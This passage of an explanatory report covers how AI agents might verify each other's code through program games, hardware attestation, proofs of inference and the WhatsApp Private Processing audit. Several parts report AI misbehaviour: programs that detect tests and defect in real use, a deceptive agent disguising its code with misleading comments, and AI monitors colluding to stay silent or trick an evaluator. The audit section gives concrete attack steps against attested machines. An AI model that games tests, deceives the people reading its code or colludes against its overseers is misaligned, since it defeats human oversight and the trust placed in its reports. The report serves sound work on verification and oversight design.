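Testing is another common source of partial information. B can send test inputs to A's program and observe its answers without seeing any code. But suppose A can write a program that recognises tests, cooperates in all of them, and defects in the real interaction. B then sees the same results as it would from an honest program, so it cooperates with either. A gets 3 by submitting the honest program and 5 with the other. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter such behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. They connect this to evaluation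 awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

Testing can deter a cheating program that sometimes fails to recognize tests. Suppose the program has a 5% chance of mistaking each test for the real interaction and defecting, and B defects if it sees a single defection. The program passes n independent tests with probability 0.95ⁿ. With the standard payoffs, cheating beats cooperating only if it goes unnoticed more than half the time, so 14 tests are enough to deter it (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). If the program always recognizes tests, no number of them is enough. Assuming independence also favors the tester, because tests that one person wrote in one style may all share the same giveaway.

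### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study the range between full transparency and none, Duclaux and colleagues repeated their eight-program experiment with partial information. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, the eight include four programs that simulate the opponent:

- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent would do against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot.
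- OBot cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they would cooperate with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that copies its opponent's move.

The researchers adapted each program to act on a belief about its opponent's identity, using a caution level α. A program cooperates if its belief assigns a probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. DupocBot loses its protection against exploitation as a result, because with α = 0.8, for example, it may cooperate when there is a 20% chance that the opponent is a program it would have defected against.

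The experiments used two kinds of transparency map. Behavioural maps make it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against most of the eight opponents, and syntactic maps do the same for programs with similar code. The transparency level t is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, that uncertainty is 3 bits, equivalent to three yes-or-no questions, so at t = 0.5 the signal removes 1.5 bits on average.

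The table gives the lowest level of transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which an equilibrium with full cooperation existed.

| Caution level α | Behavioural maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural maps and α = 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and it remained at every higher level. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

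The researchers also repeated their simulation of replicator dynamics, in which higher-earning programs spread. At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, none did, and nearly all settled on mutual defection. The exceptions, in three narrow ranges of the behavioural maps, cycled without settling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

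These numbers use the group's own payoffs rather than the standard ones, and they assume one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high caution levels it can also appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and then return.

A more serious limit for agreements between rivals is that players could choose only from eight known programs. A real cheat would write a new program designed to look cooperative. The thresholds therefore indicate how much information players need to tell known programs apart, and a verifier facing a determined opponent would need more.

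### Cooperating with similar programs

Two agents might also cooperate after learning only how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives a single number measuring how much it differs from the other. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might infer their similarity from a shared code base.

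In a simple example, each player picks a threshold, and their program cooperates if a reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both always cooperate.

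Suppose A lowers its threshold by a small amount x, hoping to defect a little more often. The gap is now x, so B's program receives a larger difference and defects with probability x. A's program receives the larger difference too and also has a lower threshold, so it defects with probability 2x. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the game, T is 4 and the other payoffs are the standard ones. A then gets 3 − x on average, so deviating lowers A's average payoff.

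With the standard T = 5, A gets 3 + x − 2x², which is more than 3 for small x. A does best by lowering its threshold by a quarter, which gives it an average of 3.125, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. A more sensitive measure restores it. If the reported difference is twice the gap plus the same noise, A defects with probability 3x and B with probability 2x. A's payoff is then 3 − 6x², so A no longer gains by deviating. When the temptation to defect is greater, a small change in one program has to produce a larger response from the other to sustain cooperation.

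Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that, for any outcome giving each player at least their minimax value, some measure of how much the players' programs differ supports that outcome in equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. A pair of attested hashes could provide that signal. So if the players have agreed on the programs beforehand, attestation can in principle support every outcome that full transparency can.

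That freedom includes unfair deals, such as the earlier split of 4 to 1.5. A second theorem rules them out under stricter conditions. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and reveal little when the difference is large. The game must be symmetric, and each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. With T = 4, the game meets the payoff condition, because defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 against either action. With T = 5, defecting raises it by 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the theorem does not apply.

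Learning to cooperate this way is harder than showing that an equilibrium exists. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When each network only learned to respond to the other, all 26 runs ended in roughly mutual defection. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. With that stage, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the added stage, but less once they trained against each other.

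### Revealing secrets to a committed partner

Sometimes a player would gain by revealing a secret but fears how the other side will use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not.

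Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, so a strong country 2 accepts no less than 0.7 and a weak one no less than 0.3. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is strong, it does better to offer 0.3. It then gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 on average, compared with 0.3 if it offers 0.7, which even a strong rival would accept. But a strong country 2 refuses the offer of 0.3 and they go to war, although both would have preferred a peaceful split that gave country 2 0.8 and country 1 0.2.

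Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspection even though refusing leads to war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each player submit a device that reads the other players' devices, then decides both what to do and what to reveal. Country 2's device would disclose its secrets only if country 1's device was committed to offering the agreed split and leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 submitted anything else, country 2's device would reveal nothing and switch to a punishment. The device must check before it discloses because some punishments work only while the player who deviated doesn't know the secret.

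"Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" studies devices that let agents reveal private information only if the others make suitable commitments. It proves that agents with these devices can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever their private information, at least what they would expect if the others punished them. These outcomes include ones that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The paper also constructs programs that approximate these equilibria by extending the simulation method of grounded FairBot.

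The result assumes that players can withhold information but cannot disclose anything false, and that their devices bind them. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe it as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate, which present systems cannot reach. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical objection that agents still have to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, and that different implementations may be incompatible. Country 2 can keep its weak point secret during the negotiation, but it has to reveal the rule it uses to decide whether to disclose that weak point.

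### Language models as readers of code

Even an agent that receives another's full code may understand only part of it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. This avoids the need for proofs, but the interpretations are occasionally wrong.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how often models make such mistakes. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed comments and replaced strategy names so that a model could not rely on recognising a label such as "Tit for Tat". In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

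The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the strategies' names masked and 84.2% with all names obscured. It scored 87.6% on the original code, so it was evidently following the program's logic rather than relying on names. Strategies that acted partly at random were harder for the models to predict.

A second experiment tested what models do with this ability. Agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote programs to play against each other. Before each round, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Its own program could also read the opponent's current code while playing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten trials of ten rounds for each pairing in two games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, repeated ten times within each round. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins.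 A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

The researchers gave each agent one of three goals. Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or harming their opponents, selfish agents tried to maximise their score, and deceptive agents were allowed to mislead. All three kinds generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents.

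Which agents succeeded in the long run depended on the game. In simulated populations where higher-scoring types became more common, selfish agents took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

One deceptive agent planned to use harmless-looking names and misleading comments to make a program that predicted its opponent's next move look like a simple rule for chasing coins. Attestation would correctly identify such a program, but a reader could still misjudge it. The strategies in the library were not designed to fool a reader, so the 88% score is weak evidence about code written to mislead.

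The experiment is also weaker evidence about one-time encounters. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted to earlier results instead. A smaller test has the same limitation. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds. But the instructions also suggested falling back on strategies such as tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in repeated play without reading any code.

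Newer models have since surpassed o4-mini and Kimi-K2. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six more recent models consistently defected in one-time dilemmas. Cooperation improved most when the models could sign contracts with payments attached or hand their decisions to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. The results suggest that capable models need some such mechanism to cooperate in a single encounter, though the models in this study could not read each other's code.

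In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested transparency using strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted nine strategies and decided what each would do when paired with every other strategy and with itself. A strategy that shares only with strategies that would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4.

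GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions. By comparison, Glass notes that in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

When two copies of the winning strategy meet, their rules allow either mutual sharing or mutual taking. DupocBot reaches cooperation in this situation through Löb's theorem, but here the model that interpreted the rules simply chose sharing. The players also relied on the same honest interpreter. Rival governments would each use their own, with no guarantee that both interpreters would read an ambiguous rule the same way.

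### Transparency can also support collusion

Cooperation between AI systems can harm the people who rely on them. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work and report problems. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather neither report than both report, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues warn that whatever helps agents cooperate could then help them collude against human interests. In their experiments, programs generally cooperated more in this dilemma when they were more transparent to each other. They conclude that designers of oversight systems should control what the agents can learn about each other.

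According to the undetectable-deviations theorem, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapses if even one player can deviate undetectably. A designer could therefore, in theory, prevent collusion between two agents by hiding one agent's behaviour from the other. Human overseers could still receive attestations from both agents, as long as the agents did not receive each other's.

It is unclear how far this would work with real models. The theorem assumes that each agent maximises its own payoff, but Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator even when this seemed to be against their individual interests. Agents may also know that they come from the same model family, and a designer may not be able to hide that similarity by withholding their code and attestations.

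## How does a chip prove which code it is running?

The theorems about program games assume that any information one program gets about another is true. Attestation has to supply that information even if the machine's owner wants to deceive the verifier. It relies on a signing key the owner cannot read and a record of loaded code the owner cannot rewrite.

### Recording code as the machine starts

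A chip maker builds a secret into each processor, derives a signing key from it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The maker also puts the first code the machine runs in memory that nobody can change afterwards.

When the machine powers on, this first code hashes the next stage of software, records the hash, and only then starts that stage. Each later stage does the same for its successor, a procedure called measured boot. The record sits in a register that returns to zero when the power comes on. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register and can only update it by the rule

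new value = H(old value, H(component)).

As a toy example, suppose that hashes have two digits (real ones usually have at least 256 bits) and that H(x, y) is the last two digits of 7x + y. The firmware hashes to 21, the boot loader (which starts the operating system) to 34, and an AI agent's program to 55. The table shows the register's value after each stage.

| Boot sequence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
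|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, program | 21 | 81 | 22 |
| Same order, altered boot loader (hash 35) | 21 | 82 | 29 |
| Firmware, program, boot loader | 21 | 02 | 48 |

A verifier who expects 22 would reject the other two results. If the register added up the hashes, swapping two stages would not change the result. Order can matter for safety, for example if a filter has to load before the program it restricts.

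The altered boot loader gets control of the machine only after its own hash is in the register. It can then record a false hash for the program it loads, but the register already holds 82 instead of 81. With the toy function, a false hash of 48 would still bring the register back to 22, because 7 × 82 + 48 = 622. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

Measured boot lets the altered loader run but records it, so that somebody else can decide whether to trust the machine. A separate feature, secure boot, prevents software without an approved signature from starting.

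### From a random number to a released secret

Suppose that A wants to send a confidential document to B's agent, but only if B's machine is running the agreed program in a TEE. The exchange goes as follows:

1. A sends B's machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a key pair for an encrypted connection. It asks the chip for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the connection's public key.
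3. The chip adds the measurement, its firmware version and whether debugging is switched on, then signs the report.
4. A checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the maker's published root key.
5. A checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the measurement matches the expected hash, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
6. A sends the document over the connection whose key appears in the report.

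*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains that the signature, the measurement and the nonce are the core of this procedure. Without the nonce, B could save a report from a day when the machine ran the agreed program and resend it after switching to another program.

Firmware versions matter because an owner could reinstall an old version with a known flaw. AMD therefore makes its signing key depend on both the chip's secret and the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new. Debugging matters because a debugger may let the owner read the TEE's memory.

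Including the connection's key in the report makes it harder for B to relay a report from another, honest machine. An ordinary web certificate would not be enough, because it establishes a server's identity and not the state of its software. *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, 2026) points out that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's disclosure devices depend on the same order of events. The secret is often a decryption key. A company can store its model's encrypted weights on someone else's servers and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation.

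### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, divides this work into roles in RFC 9334. The attester produces evidence, and the verifier compares it with reference values, which are the hashes and version numbers the evidence should contain. The relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide, for example, whether to release a key. The chip maker, who vouches for the hardware, and the supplier of the reference values also have roles.

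In the example, B's machine is the attester and A is both verifier and relying party. A small company might instead hire a specialist as its verifier, but then it has to trust the specialist too. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. The relying party may check certificates that lead directly to the chip maker's root key, accept a token from a cloud company that has done part of the checking, or accept a token from an online service that the chip maker runs. One machine can combine these arrangements, for example by using certificates for its CPU and a vendor's token for its GPU.

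A state that relies on a chip vendor's online service has to trust the vendor both to have made the chip properly and to answer honestly every time. The vendor's own government might also order it to stop answering.

The relying party also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, ideally someone who has examined the source code and compiled it independently. The IETF has been working on a common format for publishing such values. At the start of November 2026, the format was still a draft in the working group's final round of comments, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*.

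### What the main designs isolate and measure

The main designs differ in how much software they protect and how much of it they measure.

| Design | What it isolates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Only its own keys and registers | Firmware, boot loader and operating system, plus any later software that the system records |
| Intel SGX | Part of one application, called an enclave | The enclave's initial code, data and memory layout |
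| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The machine's initial contents, with four more registers for software that loads later |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The machine's initial memory; recording later stages takes additional software, such as a virtual TPM |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, called a realm | The realm's initial contents, with four more registers, and the platform's firmware |
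| Nvidia confidential computing | A GPU's memory and the work it does | The GPU's model, firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on |

A TPM on its own does not shield a running program from the operating system or an administrator. SGX does, and it keeps the trusted computing base small, so a verifier may only have to examine the enclave's code. This helps because specialists can misjudge even a program a few lines long. But developers have to divide their applications into protected and unprotected parts.

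Confidential virtual machines run existing software with little change, which suits large AI systems. But the measurement covers an entire operating system, with millions of lines of code that a verifier has to trust or examine. Arm also differs in that it licenses its designs to other companies, so whichever company made the chip holds the root of trust, and a verifier has to trust that company.

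### Combining evidence from CPUs and GPUs

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, but the GPU's report describes only the device and its settings, not the model. The evidence about the model has to come from the CPU, which measures the program in the confidential virtual machine. That program can contain the expected hash of the model's weights and load only weights that match it. The verifier therefore needs the CPU's report to establish which program is running, and the GPU's report to establish that the program is sending its work to a genuine, protected device.

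The two reports must also come from the same machine. Otherwise, an owner could combine a valid CPU report from one computer with a valid GPU report from another. Spina and colleagues recommend calculating the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's, for example

GPU nonce = H(verifier's nonce, H(connection's public key)).

The verifier knows both inputs, so it can repeat the calculation and reject a GPU report made for any other session.

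Data also needs protection as it moves between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, and over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in one machine. Each GPU releases the keys for its session only after its attestation passes.

When a model spans several GPUs, Spina and colleagues require a separate report from each GPU and the total number of GPUs. If any report fails, the whole machine fails. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a machine, would produce 10,000 GPU reports and 1,250 CPU reports for a single check. Repeating the check every minute would mean appraising almost 190 reports per second. Spina and colleagues leave operators to work out whether their systems can handle such loads. Models that span many machines also need protected connections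 between those machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much overhead these add.

### Checking again after startup

Most attestation still covers only startup, so it would miss an attacker who takes over the machine an hour later. Spina and colleagues wrote their framework to address this problem. Several of them work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, and the security companies Fr0ntierX and Invary also took part. The framework is still a draft. The group asked for comments by the end of August when MITRE announced the May 2026 version in *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*.

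The draft sorts evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the chip and its firmware, and the image layer covers the software an operator meant to load. Both resemble ordinary attestation. The runtime layer is the main addition. Every 60 seconds by default, the software that gathers its evidence compares critical tables in the operating system's core with their values at startup, lists the modules the core has loaded, and checks for unexpected programs or network connections.

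This evidence would be too bulky to send out every minute, and it could reveal private details of the system. The draft therefore puts the software that appraises the evidence inside or next to the TEE, and that software sends out only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail. If the verdict is fail, the relying party can withdraw the machine's access to keys.

Repeated checks shorten the time a change can go unnoticed, but they do not eliminate it. Someone who alters a system at a random moment has 30 seconds on average before the next check. That may be tolerable for a customer database, but a military command system could send an attack order in that time. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who keeps to the expected pattern of behaviour will not trigger an alarm. A remote verifier must also trust the monitoring software, which enlarges the trusted computing base.

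### What attestation costs in speed

The ongoing overhead comes mainly from isolation and encryption, since the chip signs a report only when a verifier requests one. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran AI models with protection on and off on the same machine, which had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and used Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison on one older GPU in Google's cloud.

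| Hardware | Task | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Running a model with standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Running a model with adapted software | Typically about 1% or less |
| Four B200s | Running a model with adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Running a model with adapted software | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| One H100 | Running a model | 15.0–17.5% |

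Wang and colleagues reported larger drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the loss by the slower, protected rate, while the table divides it by the normal rate. They had also switched secure boot off, so they measured a machine without its full set of protections.

The large losses on the B200s came mostly from software that wasn't written for confidential mode. The GPU's calculations ran at almost full speed, but each instruction from the CPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, and output fell from 1,772 tokens (word fragments) per second to 1,179. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential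 mode when the CPU sent each instruction separately, and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

Adapted software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Encryption cut the rate of the operation that combines results from all the GPUs from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. Training uses such operations heavily, so it loses more speed than running a finished model does. Prompts that call for short answers also lose more speed, up to about 14% on eight GPUs, because reading the prompt involves more of this traffic than writing the answer.

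These results suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid attestation on a single machine. They are weaker evidence about training frontier models, which spans thousands of machines. Asad and Grunseid also did not time attestation itself or the startup of the virtual machine.

### Proving a computation without trusted hardware

A verifier who does not trust the chip maker can instead use a zero-knowledge proof of computation. In such a proof, the prover shows that a given output follows from a given program and input, without revealing secrets such as a model's weights. The prover first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then proves that a model with those weights produced a particular reply.

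The verifier checks the result without repeating the calculation. Many of these systems use a technique called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one value. For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy add up to 9 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends the result, 5x + 2.
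2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. Since 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, the prover must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52, a sum with half as many terms.
4. They repeat this for y, which leaves a single value of g to check.

A prover who claimed a false total would have to send a different line in step 1 to pass step 2. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks the crossing point. Real systems choose from a large set of numbers, about 2¹²⁴ in one recent design. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages, which lets anyone check the finished proof later.

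Producing the proof takes the most computation. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the amount prohibitive for large language models. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 GPU processed about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. FlashProve used 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. At its rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to do this with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar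 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens of context and does not cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that covers sampling and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

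Both systems prove the computation of a copy of the model, one that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds differently depending on the hardware and software. The copy only approximates the original. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's version matched the original's most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A proof about the copy is not evidence about what the original produced, so a provider would have to serve the copy to its customers.

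*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original computation, with a tolerance for rounding. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each check has at most an even chance of missing it, and the probability that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting a bad response accepted. But with this setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 691 checks.

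Verifiers could reduce the computing needed further by demanding full proofs for only some replies, chosen at random after the prover has committed to all of them. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the reply, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 5% to the total. Suppose a prover gives a million replies and has to prove 1,000 of them. If 1% of the million are false, the chance that the sample misses every false reply is about 0.004%. If only one is false, the chance of missing it is 99.9%. Sampling therefore suits agreements in which a cheat has to break the rules often to gain anything, but not those in which a single forbidden order would be decisive.

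As Song notes, a proof establishes that the prover holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU carried it out. It also does not hide data from the prover, who has to see the input and every intermediate step. Two agents that want to pool secrets in a program that neither of their owners can inspect would still need a TEE or another form of protected computing.

Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so proving every step this way would be far too slow, and a practical scheme would have to prove only a sample of the steps.

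## What does a proof of running code leave unproved?

A verifier who accepts an attestation knows which program a machine loaded, but still has to work out what that program will do. Any gap between knowing the program and knowing its behaviour may let the owner change what the machine does undetected, because the other side still sees the same hash.

An audit of WhatsApp found many such gaps. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a service called Private Processing that summarises users' messages with an AI model. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, and the model runs in confidential virtual machines to preserve that privacy. A user's phone checks a machine's attestation and confirms that the software appears in a log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains.

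Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes four weeks of work by six consultants, who had the full source code and assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with access to the machines. They found 28 problems and rated eight high severity. An attacker could have exploited many of them without forging a signature or breaking a hash function.

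### Settings and files outside the measurement

When one of these virtual machines started, it read a disk image from its host, the computer it ran on. The image contained settings and certificates, and the measurement did not cover it. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code before its own. Hess and colleagues explain how a Meta engineer could have used it:

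1. The engineer puts a malicious program in the disk image, under a name that matches the harmless files the virtual machine expects.
2. The engineer adds a line to the settings file that points LD_PRELOAD to this program.
3. The virtual machine copies both files and runs the malicious program with full privileges.
4. A user's phone checks the attestation, finds nothing wrong and sends its messages, which the malicious program passes on to the engineer.

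Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values.

The host also supplied tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs as it starts. The consultants wrote a table for a nonexistent device and used it to put a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. The measurement did not cover these tables. Meta has since added a hash of the expected table to the measurement.

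Even a hash of the right files can leave something out. For folders of model weights and prompts, Meta hashed the contents of each file and then hashed the results together in alphabetical order of the file names, but it did not hash the names. The two folders below, with names shortened, would therefore have had the same hash.

| Contents | File name in the approved folder | File name in the altered folder |
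|---|---|---|
| LONG PROMPT | summarize_long | ignored |
| SHORT PROMPT | summarize_short | summarize_long |

With the altered folder, the service would use the short prompt for long conversations. Hess and colleagues rated the problem low severity. Their detailed results list it as unresolved, but their summary lists it as fixed. Meta replied that these folders contain no code that the virtual machine could run. Gloria Z warns of a similar problem with model weights. If a hashing scheme does not fully specify the order of the values, two models that behave very differently could share a hash.

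A complete measurement is also useless if the verifier doesn't check it properly. WhatsApp's app did not require a fresh nonce, so an attacker who once stole a machine's keys could have replayed its attestation indefinitely. The app also relied on the firmware's own report of its version instead of AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) points out that compromised old firmware could have reported a false version. The app also accepted software from a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed all three errors.

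### Changes after startup

Gloria Z notes that having a program on a machine does not guarantee that it will run. WhatsApp's virtual machines included a program that compared weights and prompts with the log. When the consultants altered a file, this program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The measurement would still have been correct, because the checking program was on the machine. Meta has since made the main service depend on the checking program.

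A startup measurement also misses later tampering. One defence is to repeat checks while the machine runs. Another is to have measured code check everything that loads after startup. Tinfoil, for example, includes a hash of its settings in the measured startup command. A small measured program then enforces those settings, checks the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a similar approach. Measured software compares each application, model and prompt with the log before loading it, and includes the evidence in every attestation. Meta also restarts the virtual machines regularly. But one channel from the host stays open while a machine runs, so that the machine can receive files such as the latest list of withdrawn software. The host may be hostile, so the machine has to check each file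 correctly.

### Binaries that nobody can trace to source code

People review source code, but a chip measures the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the binary was compiled from the reviewed source. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary, and so the same hash.

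WhatsApp's builds were not reproducible. An engineer compiled the boot loader by hand, and the system fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which an engineer replaces the boot loader with a version that checks only the first four bytes of another file's 32-byte hash. The replacement passes normal tests, and its new measurement enters the log as part of a legitimate update.

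The engineer then needs a malicious startup file whose hash begins with the same four bytes as the approved file's hash. Four bytes have 2³² possible values, so finding one takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A single small change in the boot loader makes the attack practical, and Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, even inside Meta, would discover such a change.

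Meta has since automated its builds and recorded the exact version of each outside component. But outsiders still could not reproduce the full images by the end of the audit, and Trail of Bits described this as a challenge in April 2026.

Gloria Z describes a common alternative, in which a build service such as GitHub Actions signs a statement that a binary was built from particular source code. That may satisfy WhatsApp's users, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so the Chinese government would have to trust an American company for evidence about American software.

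Researchers can also examine the binaries directly, since Meta has promised to release those in the log. It may delay a release, typically by up to 90 days, if the binary fixes a flaw that is not yet public. The audit therefore judged the service by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while as long as somebody is likely to find it later. The prospect of exposure may deter a company that depends on its reputation, but it is a weaker deterrent for a government that needs to break an agreement only once.

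### Bugs in the measured code

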